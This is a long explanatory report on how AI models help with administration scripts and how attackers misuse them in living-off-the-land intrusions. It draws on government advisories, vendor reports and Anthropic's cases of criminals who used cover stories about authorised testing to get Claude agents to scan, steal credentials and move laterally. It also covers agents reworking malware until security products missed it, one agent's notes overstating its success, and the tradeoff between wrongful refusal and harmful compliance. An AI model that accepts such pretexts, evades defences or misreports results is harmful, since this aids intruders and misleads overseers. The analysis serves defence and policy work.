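# AI help with system administration scripts and living-off-the-land attacks

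## System administration scripts and how attackers use the same tools

System administrators maintain an organisation's computers and accounts. Much of this work is repetitive, so they automate it with short programs called administration scripts. A script might create an account with the right permissions for a new employee, install the same update on four hundred laptops, run a backup every night, or gather the logs from thirty servers in one searchable place. An AI language model can write any of these from a one- or two-sentence description. But people who break into networks want to do many of the same things with the same tools, and a script that works for an administrator will usually work for an intruder too.

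### What administrators automate, and with what

Administrators write most of these scripts for a shell, a program that passes typed commands to the operating system. The best-known shell on Linux and other Unix-like systems is Bash, and the Windows counterpart is Microsoft's PowerShell. A command that works when someone types it will also work from a file, and the operating system can run that file on a schedule or whenever a user logs on.

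Much of the value of administration scripts comes from reaching other machines. PowerShell has a feature called remoting, which lets an administrator at one computer run commands on many others. According to *Keeping PowerShell* (2022), guidance from the US National Security Agency and American, British and New Zealand partners, remoting has been on by default in Windows servers since the 2012 R2 version. By default, the connecting account needs administrative privileges on the remote machine. Anyone, including an attacker, who has a working administrator's password meets that requirement.

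PowerShell is also far more widely used than its reputation as a specialist's tool suggests. The security company Bitdefender (2025) found legitimate use of it in nearly 96% of the organisations in its data, and PowerShell activity on 73% of all their machines. Its analysts had expected to see it mainly on administrators' computers. It was more widespread partly because ordinary third-party software often runs PowerShell code without opening a window.

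### Living off the land

Living off the land means attacking a system with legitimate tools already on it instead of bringing in malware. The fullest official account is by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) and nine other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand. It explains why the method works, drawing on real intrusions and the agencies' own authorised test attacks.

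Attackers use administrators' tools because they are already installed, so an intruder doesn't have to build anything or get it past a scanner. The tools are also trusted. Programs that ship with Windows carry their maker's digital signature, and security products often let them run for that reason alone. When a product blocks one, administrators tend to ask for an exception because they need the program for their own work. The tools also appear often in the logs, so one more PowerShell command on a network that runs thousands a day attracts no attention. It also leaves few of the usual traces, such as a known malicious file, that defenders share to warn one another.

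Bitdefender quotes the leader of the Black Basta ransomware group on why the group uses standard tools: "If we use standard utilities, we won't be detected."

The agencies saw the method mostly on Windows, which they attribute to how many businesses run it, but they also describe it on Linux, macOS and cloud systems. They add that many organisations buy remote-management software that can run commands on every computer they own, including the most sensitive ones, and that an intruder who gets into that software can do the same.

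### One inventory, two users

An ordinary administration script might list every user account and computer on a company's network. It queries the central directory for each account's group memberships and last login, and for each computer's version of Windows, then saves the results as a spreadsheet. The administrator can use the spreadsheet to close the accounts of people who left last year and find machines that missed an update. Security agencies encourage this kind of work. CISA and its partners recommend an inventory of the configurations, policies and installed software on each machine, so that administrators can remove whatever the machine does not need.

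An intruder who has obtained a password on that network wants the same spreadsheet, because it shows which accounts can control others and which machines are worth reaching next. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state, gathered such information inside American networks. CISA's advisory of February 2024, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access*, describes how Volt Typhoon surveyed users, groups, systems and network services, largely with utilities already on the machines.

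An administrator's script and an attacker's script could be identical, character for character. They differ in their purpose and in whether the network's owner has authorized the person to run them, neither of which is a property of the text.

People who behave like intruders sometimes have full authorization. CISA's own red teams, for example, attack networks at the owners' request to test them. Employers also sometimes hire intruders and give them access. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of Google's incident-response business, covers North Korean IT workers who got jobs under false or stolen identities. The median case went undetected for 122 days.

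A defender watching the network has some context for judging a script. CISA and its partners note that a typical business user never opens a command prompt, so an inventory script running from a sales department account is worth checking. The time of day and the machine also help, though less against a careful attacker. Volt Typhoon may in some cases have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours to avoid standing out. A model asked to write an inventory script has none of this context unless the user provides it, and the user can make it up.

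### Public catalogues of attacker behaviour

Discussions of these tools often refer to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers have been seen to use. A tactic is what the attacker wants at a given stage, such as learning about the network, and a technique is a way of getting it. The catalogue mainly serves as a common vocabulary. CISA labelled each step of Volt Typhoon's behaviour with its ATT&CK entry so that defenders elsewhere could look up the entry and check for the same step. Analysts also use the catalogue to count techniques. Security Boulevard's *80% of Att&Ck Mitre Techniques Now Dedicated to Evasion and Persistence* (2026) reports a ranking by the research group Picus Labs that places the use of command and scripting tools among the ten leading techniques.

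LOLBAS, short for Living Off The Land Binaries, Scripts and Libraries, is narrower. The project lists legitimate Windows programs that attackers can misuse. *SENTINEL* (Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting malicious commands automatically, reports that the list has at least 347 programs. CISA and its partners point readers to similar lists for Unix and macOS.

Administrators routinely use many of the programs listed in LOLBAS, so a program's presence on the list doesn't make its use suspicious. Bitdefender looked for tools that attackers often abuse and administrators rarely use, since blocking those would cause little disruption, but found only a few. Most of the tools popular with attackers were also popular with administrators. The one that appeared most often, in a third of serious attacks, was an ordinary utility for network settings. Shoeb and colleagues describe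 a starker overlap, in which the same built-in function copies a network's account database for disaster recovery or for credential theft. A model that refused every request involving a listed program would therefore refuse many legitimate requests from administrators.

### Volt Typhoon

*Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the start of Volt Typhoon's access to infrastructure on Guam and the US mainland to mid-2021 and lists the campaign as continuing. CISA (2023) and its partners issued the first joint public warning in May 2023, describing a Chinese state-sponsored group that used built-in network administration tools to blend in with routine Windows activity. By February 2024, CISA was calling living off the land a "hallmark" of the group. It had also seen signs that the intruders had kept footholds in some networks for at least five years, which would put the earliest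 well before 2021.

The February advisory describes a typical intrusion. The group studied the organisation and its IT staff, then got in through a flaw in an internet-facing device such as a firewall or router. It obtained an administrator's credentials and used them with ordinary remote-access services to move from one computer to others in the same network, which is called lateral movement. It surveyed the network, copied the database of account passwords, and then did very little except return over the following months or years to refresh the stolen credentials. The US agencies thought this behaviour fit poorly with espionage, and assessed with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical systems, such as energy and water controls, in a future crisis.

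After the break-in, most of what the group did would have looked like administration to anyone reading the logs. But Shoeb and colleagues overstate this when they write that the campaign used "exclusively signed Windows utilities". CISA says the group rarely used malware once inside, and its advisory records exceptions, including a well-known program for stealing credentials.

The group remains active. In April 2026, CISA and partners in several countries again named it as a threat to critical infrastructure, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) describes findings from Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of telecoms company Lumen. The group had been reaching its targets through chains of hijacked routers and other devices, and could rebuild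 a chain in under two minutes. The researchers had notified hundreds of victims, including telecoms, water, energy and defence organisations, and cautioned that the count was incomplete. Their findings show the scale of the campaign but add little about living off the land, because they mostly concern how the group reached networks rather than what it did inside them.

### How common such intrusions are

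Published figures come mainly from security companies, which sell protection against these attacks and don't all count the same things. Bitdefender analysed 700,000 security incidents and found built-in tools somewhere in the chain of commands in 84% of the severe ones. Separate data from its monitoring service gave 85%. This measure is broad, and would include an attack that relied on malware and used only one built-in command.

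CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) classifies 82% of the company's detections in 2025 as malware-free, up from 51% in 2020. This category is broader than living off the land, since it also covers someone who logs in to a cloud service with a stolen password and reads the files without using malware or administration tools. The rise over five years is probably more informative than the 82% figure itself.

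Mandiant gives no percentage for living-off-the-land attacks, but it does report how long intruders went unnoticed. The median was 14 days across its 2025 investigations and 122 days for espionage. Mandiant says groups that want long-term access use living-off-the-land techniques and keep custom malware to a minimum. They also delete their traces, so we can't attribute the whole difference to their choice of tools. Attackers still use malware too, and Mandiant found 224 families of it in its 2025 cases, slightly more than the year before.

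Together, the figures are fairly good evidence that most serious intrusions now involve built-in tools at some point, but it is much less clear how many depend on those tools.

### Why the agencies kept PowerShell

In their 2022 guidance, the American, British and New Zealand authorities advised organisations against removing PowerShell, even though attackers like using it. Parts of Windows do not run properly without it, and defenders use it to investigate break-ins, respond to them and automate routine protection.

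The authorities recommended configuring and monitoring PowerShell. Recent versions can pass scripts to antivirus software for scanning as they run, and can restrict what a session may do unless the administrator's policy allows it. They can also record the commands people run, even when someone has tried to disguise them. The most detailed kinds of recording are off by default, and the authorities advised turning them on where feasible. They also advised uninstalling an obsolete version that lacks these protections. CISA's notice of the guidance, *Keeping PowerShell* (2022), is now labelled as archived material that may not reflect current policy, but the 2024 guide does not reverse the advice and recommends that organisations log PowerShell activity in detail.

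The 2024 guide applies the same thinking to built-in tools in general:

- Keep detailed logs in a central place where an intruder cannot alter them.
- Establish a baseline, a record of which tools each administrator normally uses, when, and on which machines, and investigate departures from it.
- Choose a small set of administration tools, and block the rest or raise an alert when someone uses them.
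- Let only approved programs run, and divide the network so that one stolen account does not open all of it.

CISA and its partners say that no foolproof solution exists. Even well-run organisations struggle to find a few malicious commands among many legitimate ones, and when CISA's own red teams used these techniques, network defenders rarely detected them. Most of the advice also depends on information about a particular network, which its owner can collect but the maker of an AI model generally cannot.

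### Two errors, and two kinds of model

A request for an inventory script is dual-use, meaning that the answer has both legitimate and harmful uses. A model can err by giving help it should have refused under the rules (harmful compliance) or by refusing a legitimate request (wrongful refusal).

The first definition refers to rules, not outcomes. If the rules let a model write inventory scripts for anyone, and an intruder asks for one and uses it to cause harm, the model has not made the error. Any fault lies in the rules. Outcomes also can't guide the model when it has to answer, because if an administrator and an intruder send the same words with no other context, neither always answering nor always refusing suits both.

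The PowerShell guidance is a good reason to doubt that wrongful refusal is the safe error. A model that refused everything to do with PowerShell would repeat the policy that security authorities from three governments considered and rejected. It would also turn away administrators trying to switch on the logging that exposes intruders.

The seriousness of both errors depends on what the model can do. A chatbot only writes text, so somebody has to read the script, decide to run it and have an account with the necessary access. Any of those steps may stop a bad script or a bad user. An agent is an AI model that runs commands and acts on the results. When it complies with a harmful request, it has already acted on a machine, and it may take a dozen more actions before a person looks.

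Agents also tend to have a lot of access. In ITPro's *AI agents could make living off the land attacks ‘much more dangerous’*, Zeki Turedi of CrowdStrike says that organisations give agents "the full privilege of the human user", and argues that an agent can in theory reach parts of a company that PowerShell cannot. Turedi's employer sells protection against this, and "in theory" is an important qualification, since an agent can reach only what its owner has connected it to. Still, an agent with an administrator's account is a trusted tool already present on the system, and an intruder who gains control of it can use it for a living-off-the-land attack. An agent does have more evidence than a chatbot for judging whether a command is legitimate, because it can often see which machine it is on, which account it is using and what its last command returned.

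## What the public record shows about attackers using AI for scripts

AI companies and security companies that respond to break-ins have both published evidence on how attackers use AI to write scripts. Staff at AI companies can read a user's requests and the model's responses, but they often can't see what happened afterwards on a victim's network. Security companies may recover the script, but they can rarely prove that a model wrote it. Only a few published cases have good evidence of both the AI use and the attack.

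### Anthropic's study of banned accounts

The most detailed company records come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned other accounts in that period too, but the researchers chose these because they knew enough about each one to classify what its user had been doing.

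They summarized each account's activity, identified the techniques in it, and matched each technique to its entry in the ATT&CK catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations, about 17 per account, covering 482 different techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics.

They also gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100. It adds up three parts: the threat posed by the person behind the account, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact.

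Security analysts more often calculate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any factor is zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks one of the three will fail. Guru and colleagues instead wanted to know which cases of AI misuse deserve a defender's attention. They give the example of a beginner who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces working attack code. Multiplication would give a risk of zero because the beginner has no malicious intent, even though the code is dangerous. It would also give zero for someone who built working malware but had no known victim yet. If the three parts scored 0, 25 and 25, for example, the sum would be 50 but the product would be zero.

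The drawback is that the score doesn't predict anything. A score of 60 doesn't mean an account has a 60% chance of carrying out a successful attack.

### What the banned users wanted

In 574 of the 832 accounts (69%), attackers used Claude before an attack to develop capabilities, which is ATT&CK's term for building their own tools. Nearly all of these attackers were developing malware. Defence evasion, meaning attempts to hide from security products or disable them, appeared in 84.4% of accounts. In more than half, attackers sought help collecting data from compromised machines.

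Far fewer accounts, only 54 (6.5%), used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving through a network after getting into it. Fewer than 12 used it with the remote-login services that administrators use every day. Attacks on the central directory of a Windows network were also relatively rare, although they are common in real intrusions.

Anthropic's study may understate how often intruders ask AI for administration scripts, because it includes only accounts that the company's staff and automated checks recognised as malicious. A user who asks for malware is much easier to recognise than one who asks for an inventory of computers. An intruder who asked only for ordinary scripts, and explained them plausibly, might never have entered the data. The study also covers only Claude, so it misses anyone who used another company's model or ran one on their own hardware.

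The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement had a mean risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832 accounts. Guru and colleagues found that lateral movement distinguished high-risk accounts better than any other technique. Logging in to other machines remotely, using stolen local accounts, and extracting stored passwords were each three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group. Some of this gap may come from the design of the score, because the researchers say lateral movement and password extraction carry the highest risk weight. They tested for similar circularity with technical skill by removing it from the score, which did not change the ranking much, but they report no such test for lateral movement.

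The number of techniques a person used correlated only weakly with risk (0.27), as did technical skill (0.28). For anyone designing rules for a model, a long list of alarming topics in a conversation may be less informative than signs that the user is already working inside someone else's network.

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Over the same period, observations of account discovery, which is what an inventory script does, rose by 8.9%, while capability development fell by 12%. Guru and colleagues think attackers are moving from preparation towards live intrusions, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The data for each half-year include only the accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe, so a change in what its investigators looked for could produce the same trend.

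Four in five of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But users with only the chat interface were about as risky, by this measure, as Claude Code users. A person can copy a script from a chat window and run it by hand, and the study gives no reason to treat chat requests as harmless.

### The first agent-run intrusions

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal, labelled GTG-2002 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group), who used Claude Code to steal data and extort its owners. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals and emergency services. Claude Code scanned for vulnerable remote-access systems. Once the criminal was inside a network, Claude Code identified important servers, extracted credentials and advised on how to reach other machines. The criminal's standing instructions to Claude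 Code included a cover story about authorised security testing.

Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the group went after about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. This group also used a cover story, persuading Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests.

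GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 in the later study, although Guru and colleagues found only 30 techniques in its record. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar number, and several low-risk accounts had more. The group's tools were also ordinary open-source programs that security testers use. The group connected Claude Code to these programs, and the agent chose which to use, ran them, read the results and decided what to do next. The researchers attribute the group's danger to this chaining of steps, for which ATT&CK has no entry. The 80 to 90% figure is the AI's share of the work, and we can infer little from it about how much the same group could have done without AI.

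### The September 2026 cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. They are therefore good evidence of what attackers have managed to do with a model, but no evidence of how often they do it.

GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage group with more than 20 targets, including Ukrainian and European government bodies and makers of military drones. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group connected to the Russian state. The group used AI in every phase of its work. AI agents set up phishing sites, ran commands on victims' machines, harvested credentials, moved through networks and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security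 product detected one of the group's tools, agents reworked the tool until the product no longer detected it.

Even so, stolen credentials gave the group much of its access. At a North African government technology authority, it stole credentials for the remote-access device and used them to take over the server that manages the organisation's accounts. It took more than 300,000 national identity records. It also used stolen administrator logins at companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to send malware to guests. Anthropic cites a July 2026 report by Microsoft Threat Intelligence on the same hotel method, which Microsoft calls CaptiveCrunch. The citation covers only the method of theft and delivery, so the evidence about Claude's part is still Anthropic's own.

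The cases Anthropic groups as GTG-50014 are closer to everyday administration. The operators were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the owner pays. Most of their intrusions began with compromised credentials. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used an existing scanning program to search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code.

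AI did much of the work after that. An operator would set a general goal, such as retrieving data with a particular stolen credential. The agent then examined the victim's systems, wrote and ran scripts, summarised what it found and tried again until it finished. According to Anthropic, the operator very often did not understand the systems involved. A new administrator who has inherited an undocumented network might ask an agent for similar help.

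Some of these intrusions were fast. In one, an attacker used a single stolen developer token (a credential that lets software act for a user) to take full control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

### Stolen keys to AI services

The GTG-50014 operators also stole API keys, the codes that give a program access to a paid AI service. They used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic compares this to living off the land because the attacker uses an AI service that the victim already has. The victim pays for the computing, and the activity appears under the victim's name. The attacker can also sell the key.

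Other attackers also used stolen keys. GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist working alone, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, which included European political parties and media organisations. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, switched automatically to victims' keys after stealing them. In all these cases the keys came from Anthropic's customers, and the attackers did not break into Anthropic's own systems.

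Google has seen demand for such access grow, with underground prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubling in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. An account's history is one of the few pieces of context an AI company has about a request, and a stolen key makes it less reliable because the history belongs to a legitimate customer.

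### How much people still did

The September cases vary in how much the attackers left to AI. Some used Claude as an engineering assistant and carried out the attack themselves. Others had it run commands against victims while a person chose each target. In the most autonomous cases, groups of agents attacked several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision.

People mostly still decided whom to attack, how to make money from the results, and whether the results were any good. GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators that included two undergraduates, ran teams of AI agents that surveyed foreign government networks, but concentrated its hands-on work on victims in China. Anthropic also reports that several of the most serious compromises came from operations where a person directed every step.

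The operations used stolen passwords, phishing, unpatched devices and exposed services, as intruders did before AI, and none relied on an entirely new kind of attack.

### Reports from Google and others

Google's evidence is broader than one company's account records. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) lists its sources as Mandiant's investigations of break-ins, activity on Google's Gemini models, and the group's own research. Each source has a bias. Mandiant's cases come from organisations that hired it after an incident, and Gemini's records leave out attackers who prefer another model.

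Google's September 2026 edition contains a case much like those of GTG-50014. According to the news site CyberInsider, an attacker who had already compromised an organisation's cloud systems used an AI coding chatbot and a set of prepared instructions to build an automated credential-harvesting operation. Its AI agents managed the scans and fixed errors, and the operation compromised thousands of credentials belonging to third parties. The attacker planned, built and ran it in less than six hours. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) identifies the attacker as TeamPCP.

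Google's researchers thought the agents' speed and independence mattered more than the techniques, which were familiar. They had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous process to find and exploit unknown software flaws in real targets. One espionage group linked to China had tried and failed to build an agent that would survey a target's network by itself.

SecurityWeek also reports that Basin Castle, another group linked to China, asked language models to troubleshoot commands it was using after a break-in. IT staff use chatbots for this constantly. When someone pastes in a failed command and its error message, the model has very little evidence of whether they are an intruder or an administrator.

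An attacker may also use models from more than one company. In *AI Security 2026* (2026), the security company Sophos mentions an attacker who targeted Mexican government organisations and used both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT models to generate scripts. Each company's records might show only part of the operation.

Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Attacks Skirt Corporate Defenses With AI, Cloud Intrusions* reports CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% in 2025. The label describes the attackers, so a group that used AI to write phishing emails could count as AI-enabled even if it wrote all its scripts by hand. CrowdStrike also found that AI mostly improved existing methods.

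### An AI-written inventory script in a real attack

*Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, by the security company Huntress, describes an attack that used almost exactly the kind of inventory script that administrators write. Huntress investigated the intrusion on 3 June 2026 and published its analysis on 8 July.

The attacker used working credentials to log in to a Windows server through Microsoft's standard remote desktop service, apparently after first entering through the organisation's remote-access VPN. Within minutes they ran a PowerShell script that listed the network's users, computers, groups and links to other domains. The script saved the lists as spreadsheets, produced a formatted summary page and compressed everything into one file. About half an hour later, the attacker brought in a legitimate cloud file-transfer program that criminals often use to steal data. They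 then used a known tool to look for more shared folders.

AI contributed the script that surveyed the network. The attacker got in with stolen credentials and used existing tools for the rest. Ready-made tools could also have done the survey, and Huntress says AI "isn't changing the game" in this incident. Unlike those tools, the script was new, so a security product that searches for known files would not have recognised it. Its behaviour was still visible, and Huntress could rebuild the whole script because Windows had recorded the PowerShell code, using the kind of detailed logging that the security agencies recommend.

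Huntress calls the script "undeniably" AI-generated. It bases this on several clues:

- The title announced that the script was "100% working" and "fully fixed", as if someone had returned errors to a chatbot until it produced a version that ran.
- The code still contained an example server name that the user was supposed to replace.
- It tried five different ways to find the server that manages the network's accounts, where a person would probably choose one or two.
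- It printed its progress in several colours and made a polished report that a thief had little use for.

Together these signs make AI authorship very likely, but "undeniably" is too strong. People also leave placeholders in scripts they copy from websites, and some administrators like coloured text. Huntress had no chat log or account record to confirm the inference. Investigators are also more likely to identify AI-written scripts this way when attackers haven't cleaned them up. The evidence would have been much weaker if the attacker had deleted the title and filled in the server name.

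We also can't tell from the script what the attacker asked for. The request might have mentioned a break-in, or it might have looked like any administrator's request for an inventory. Without seeing the request, we can't tell whether the model's response broke its developer's rules. Most of what the script did would be unremarkable if the network's own administrator had run it, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* calls it malware.

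IBM had slightly better evidence on this point from a ransomware attack involving Slopoly, malware it judged "likely" to be AI-generated. VPN Central's *IBM finds ‘Slopoly,’ likely AI-generated malware linked to Hive0163 ransomware attack* lists stylistic clues similar to Huntress's, such as wordy comments and an unused function. But the variable names suggested that the code had a malicious purpose from the start. IBM inferred that the model's safeguards had failed or that the attacker had got around them.

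### A year of Sophos cases

Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* gives some idea of how often investigators can find AI in real incidents. Sophos reviewed cases from its monitoring service for the year ending in June 2026. Its staff had tagged 86 of them as involving AI. In 25, developers' legitimate AI tools had set off an alarm, and 27 mentioned AI only incidentally. Sophos confirmed the remaining 34 and added four from other investigations.

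In 35 of those 38 cases, the attackers exploited AI products or their names, mostly by offering fake installers for Claude and similar software. Only three involved attackers using AI themselves, and the evidence for that ranged from conclusive to circumstantial.

The conclusive case was an attack on a financial services organisation. Sophos recovered the source code of a program that let the attacker control Windows machines through the messaging service Slack. The code's public history listed changes by both a Claude account and a human developer, so AI helped build the program. But the attacker had entered through a flaw in the organisation's web application and used a ready-made program to tunnel network traffic. Sophos's products detected the remote-control program when it reached a monitored machine.

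The developer publicly described the program as a tool for administering their own Windows machines. That would be a reasonable purpose for a request to a coding agent, but there were other clues. The code at first used an internal name containing a common abbreviation for remote-access malware, and the developer later replaced that name with a blander one.

Sophos suspects that AI wrote some of the tools used in one ransomware attack, but warns against treating the circumstantial evidence as proof. The attack's PowerShell code had comments describing each step, and the ransomware was so crude that it encrypted its own ransom note.

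The third attacker ran about a dozen AI agents on a rogue device inside a customer's network, where they wrote malware and tested it against security products. Sophos could examine the device, so the evidence is strong that AI cut development from weeks to days. The agents recorded near-universal success against the products in their notes, but Sophos's analysts did not think the evidence fully supported this. The analysts also found no sign that the finished malware contained AI. The same operator later stole data and deployed ransomware.

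Three cases in a year is a minimum, and the true number is probably higher than any security company can prove. As Sophos points out, AI assistance often leaves no trace that a monitoring product can record. A command produces the same log entry whether the person typing it remembered it or got it from a chatbot.

It is also possible to overcount attackers' use of AI. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that suspicious activity triggered by AI agents was growing 2.5 times as fast as such activity triggered by people. These were leads for analysts to investigate, and many may have had innocent explanations, given how many of Sophos's tagged cases turned out to be developers' ordinary tools.

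### Malware that asks a model for commands

LameHug is malware that requests commands from a language model while running on the victim's computer and executes them, instead of running a script that someone prepared with a chatbot. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported it in July 2025 and attributed it with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian state hacking group.

Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* describes how the attackers emailed LameHug to victims in attachments disguised as official documents. Once running, LameHug prompted an open-weight model for Windows commands to survey the machine and collect files. An open-weight model's parameters are public, so anyone can run it outside its developer's control. The attackers used a copy on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

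AI supplied the commands, while a deceptive email and a conventional program did everything needed to run them. A model can't detect that a request for survey commands came from malware unless the request contains some other sign of it.

Malware that gets its commands this way is harder to analyse from its file alone, because the file doesn't contain the commands. But the malware has to contact an AI service, and Sophos considers that traffic one of the few reliable signs of an infection.

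Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported that attackers had begun using AI-enabled malware in active operations. There are few examples, and the number looks larger because Google calls LameHug by a different name, PROMPTSTEAL. PROMPTFLUX, which uses Gemini to help rewrite its own code, was experimental. PromptLock, which researchers first presented as AI-powered ransomware, was most likely an academic demonstration. By mid-2026, Sophos had not confirmed any AI-enabled malware among its own customers.

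### ARTEX and similar frameworks

By October 2026, investigators were more concerned about ready-made software for running teams of agents. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warned of highly automated intrusions by attackers using such frameworks. The frameworks' developers generally present them as tools for penetration testing, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Like administration scripts, the frameworks have both legitimate and malicious uses, but they can do far more.

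The agent framework ARTEX appeared on GitHub in July 2026 under the pseudonym Autumn-27. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), the operator gives it a target and an objective. A planning agent divides the objective into tasks, and other agents perform them with ordinary security tools. The framework keeps a shared record of their findings, and the operator needs to do relatively little once the work begins.

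ARTEX has no model of its own and sends its requests to outside models. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert from 13 November, lists Claude and GPT among the compatible models. But Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheaper ones, were the most common on the attacker-controlled installations that investigators examined. The FBI attributes this to their capability, low cost and lack of observable guardrails for this kind of work.

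The FBI says that criminals and other attackers have used ARTEX since at least August. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Another campaign affected customers of a cloud backup service and gave the attackers access to the accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. In some intrusions, the attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

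The agents did a good deal of administrative scripting. The FBI describes them repeatedly running PowerShell scripts against the servers that manage a Windows network's accounts, and listing more than 110,000 entries from the central directory. Access came from familiar weaknesses, including leaked credentials, stolen VPN settings, weak administrator passwords and flaws in web applications. In the lateral movement the FBI describes, the agents tried several ways to reach those servers, but security software on the machines blocked these attempts.

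One operator can now attempt a very large number of intrusions. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarises CrowdStrike's account of Vapor Panda, a China-linked group that directed ARTEX agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days in October. Trent stresses that a person was directing the agents. The figure counts every organisation the group targeted, whether or not it broke into them.

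ARTEX's developer, who had said the tool was for authorised tests, withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and modified versions are still available. By early November, researchers had found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, and Cisco Talos found more than 700 for PentAGI, a similar framework that two of the groups in Anthropic's September cases also used. These counts can include legitimate testers and people just trying out the software, so they don't measure the number of attackers.

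They also leave out operators who kept the control panel private. Much of what investigators know about ARTEX comes from installations that attackers failed to secure and from intrusions that victims noticed, and the FBI describes its traffic as noisy. Careful operators are probably underrepresented. When attackers pair a framework with DeepSeek or a model on their own machines, their requests don't appear in the records that Anthropic and Google use for their reports.

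## How much AI help adds to an attacker's ability

Published records show what attackers did with AI, but rarely what they could have done with the other resources available to them. The difference is called uplift. If an intruder gets an inventory script from a chatbot but could have downloaded a similar one in five minutes, the uplift is about five minutes saved. If the intruder would otherwise have given up, the uplift is everything the script enabled them to do.

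Researchers have run trials in which people attempt hacking tasks with or without AI, and have tested what AI agents can do without human help. A randomised trial with 2025 chatbots found that they added little to people's ability, while in 2026 tests, agents completed whole simulated attacks. These results are compatible because the models improved a great deal in between and the two methods measure different things.

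### How to measure uplift

An uplift trial gives AI to some participants, withholds it from others and compares the results. To measure what AI adds to public information, the trial has to let the comparison group search the internet, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) did in a study of biology tasks. Otherwise the measured uplift includes the benefit of facts that participants could have found with a search engine.

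Researchers also need to assign AI access at random. Hack The Box, a company that runs cybersecurity training and competitions, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Hack The Box reports that among teams that attempted at least one challenge, 73.3% of the AI-assisted teams succeeded, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. If teams chose whether to use an agent, the ones that did may have been stronger to begin with, which would explain part of the gap.

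In the same competition, experienced teams gained from AI, but less skilled teams did worse with it. The average effect across both groups could be near zero even though AI made a large difference to each.

The choice of task matters too, because an intrusion is a chain of steps and one failure can end it. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a person has an independent 80% chance of getting past each one. Their chance of finishing is about 11% (0.8^10). If AI raises the chance at each step to 90%, the chance of finishing roughly triples, to about 35%. But if AI helps with nine of the steps and the person can't do the tenth at all, the chance of finishing stays at zero. A study that scores isolated tasks could therefore greatly underestimate or overestimate how much AI helps with a whole attack.

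Speed and success also need to be measured separately. AI may only save time for an experienced intruder who already knows how to survey a network, but it may let a beginner do something they couldn't do before. Saving time can still matter, because a faster intruder can attack more organisations or finish before defenders react.

Even a well-designed trial measures only part of AI's effect on crime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) divides that effect into the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely each attack is to succeed and how much harm it does. A trial mostly measures the likelihood of success, and it can't show how many people would take up hacking because AI had made it easier. The paper fills such gaps with estimates from experts and language models, which it links to benchmark scores, so its results are also estimates.

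### The RAND trial

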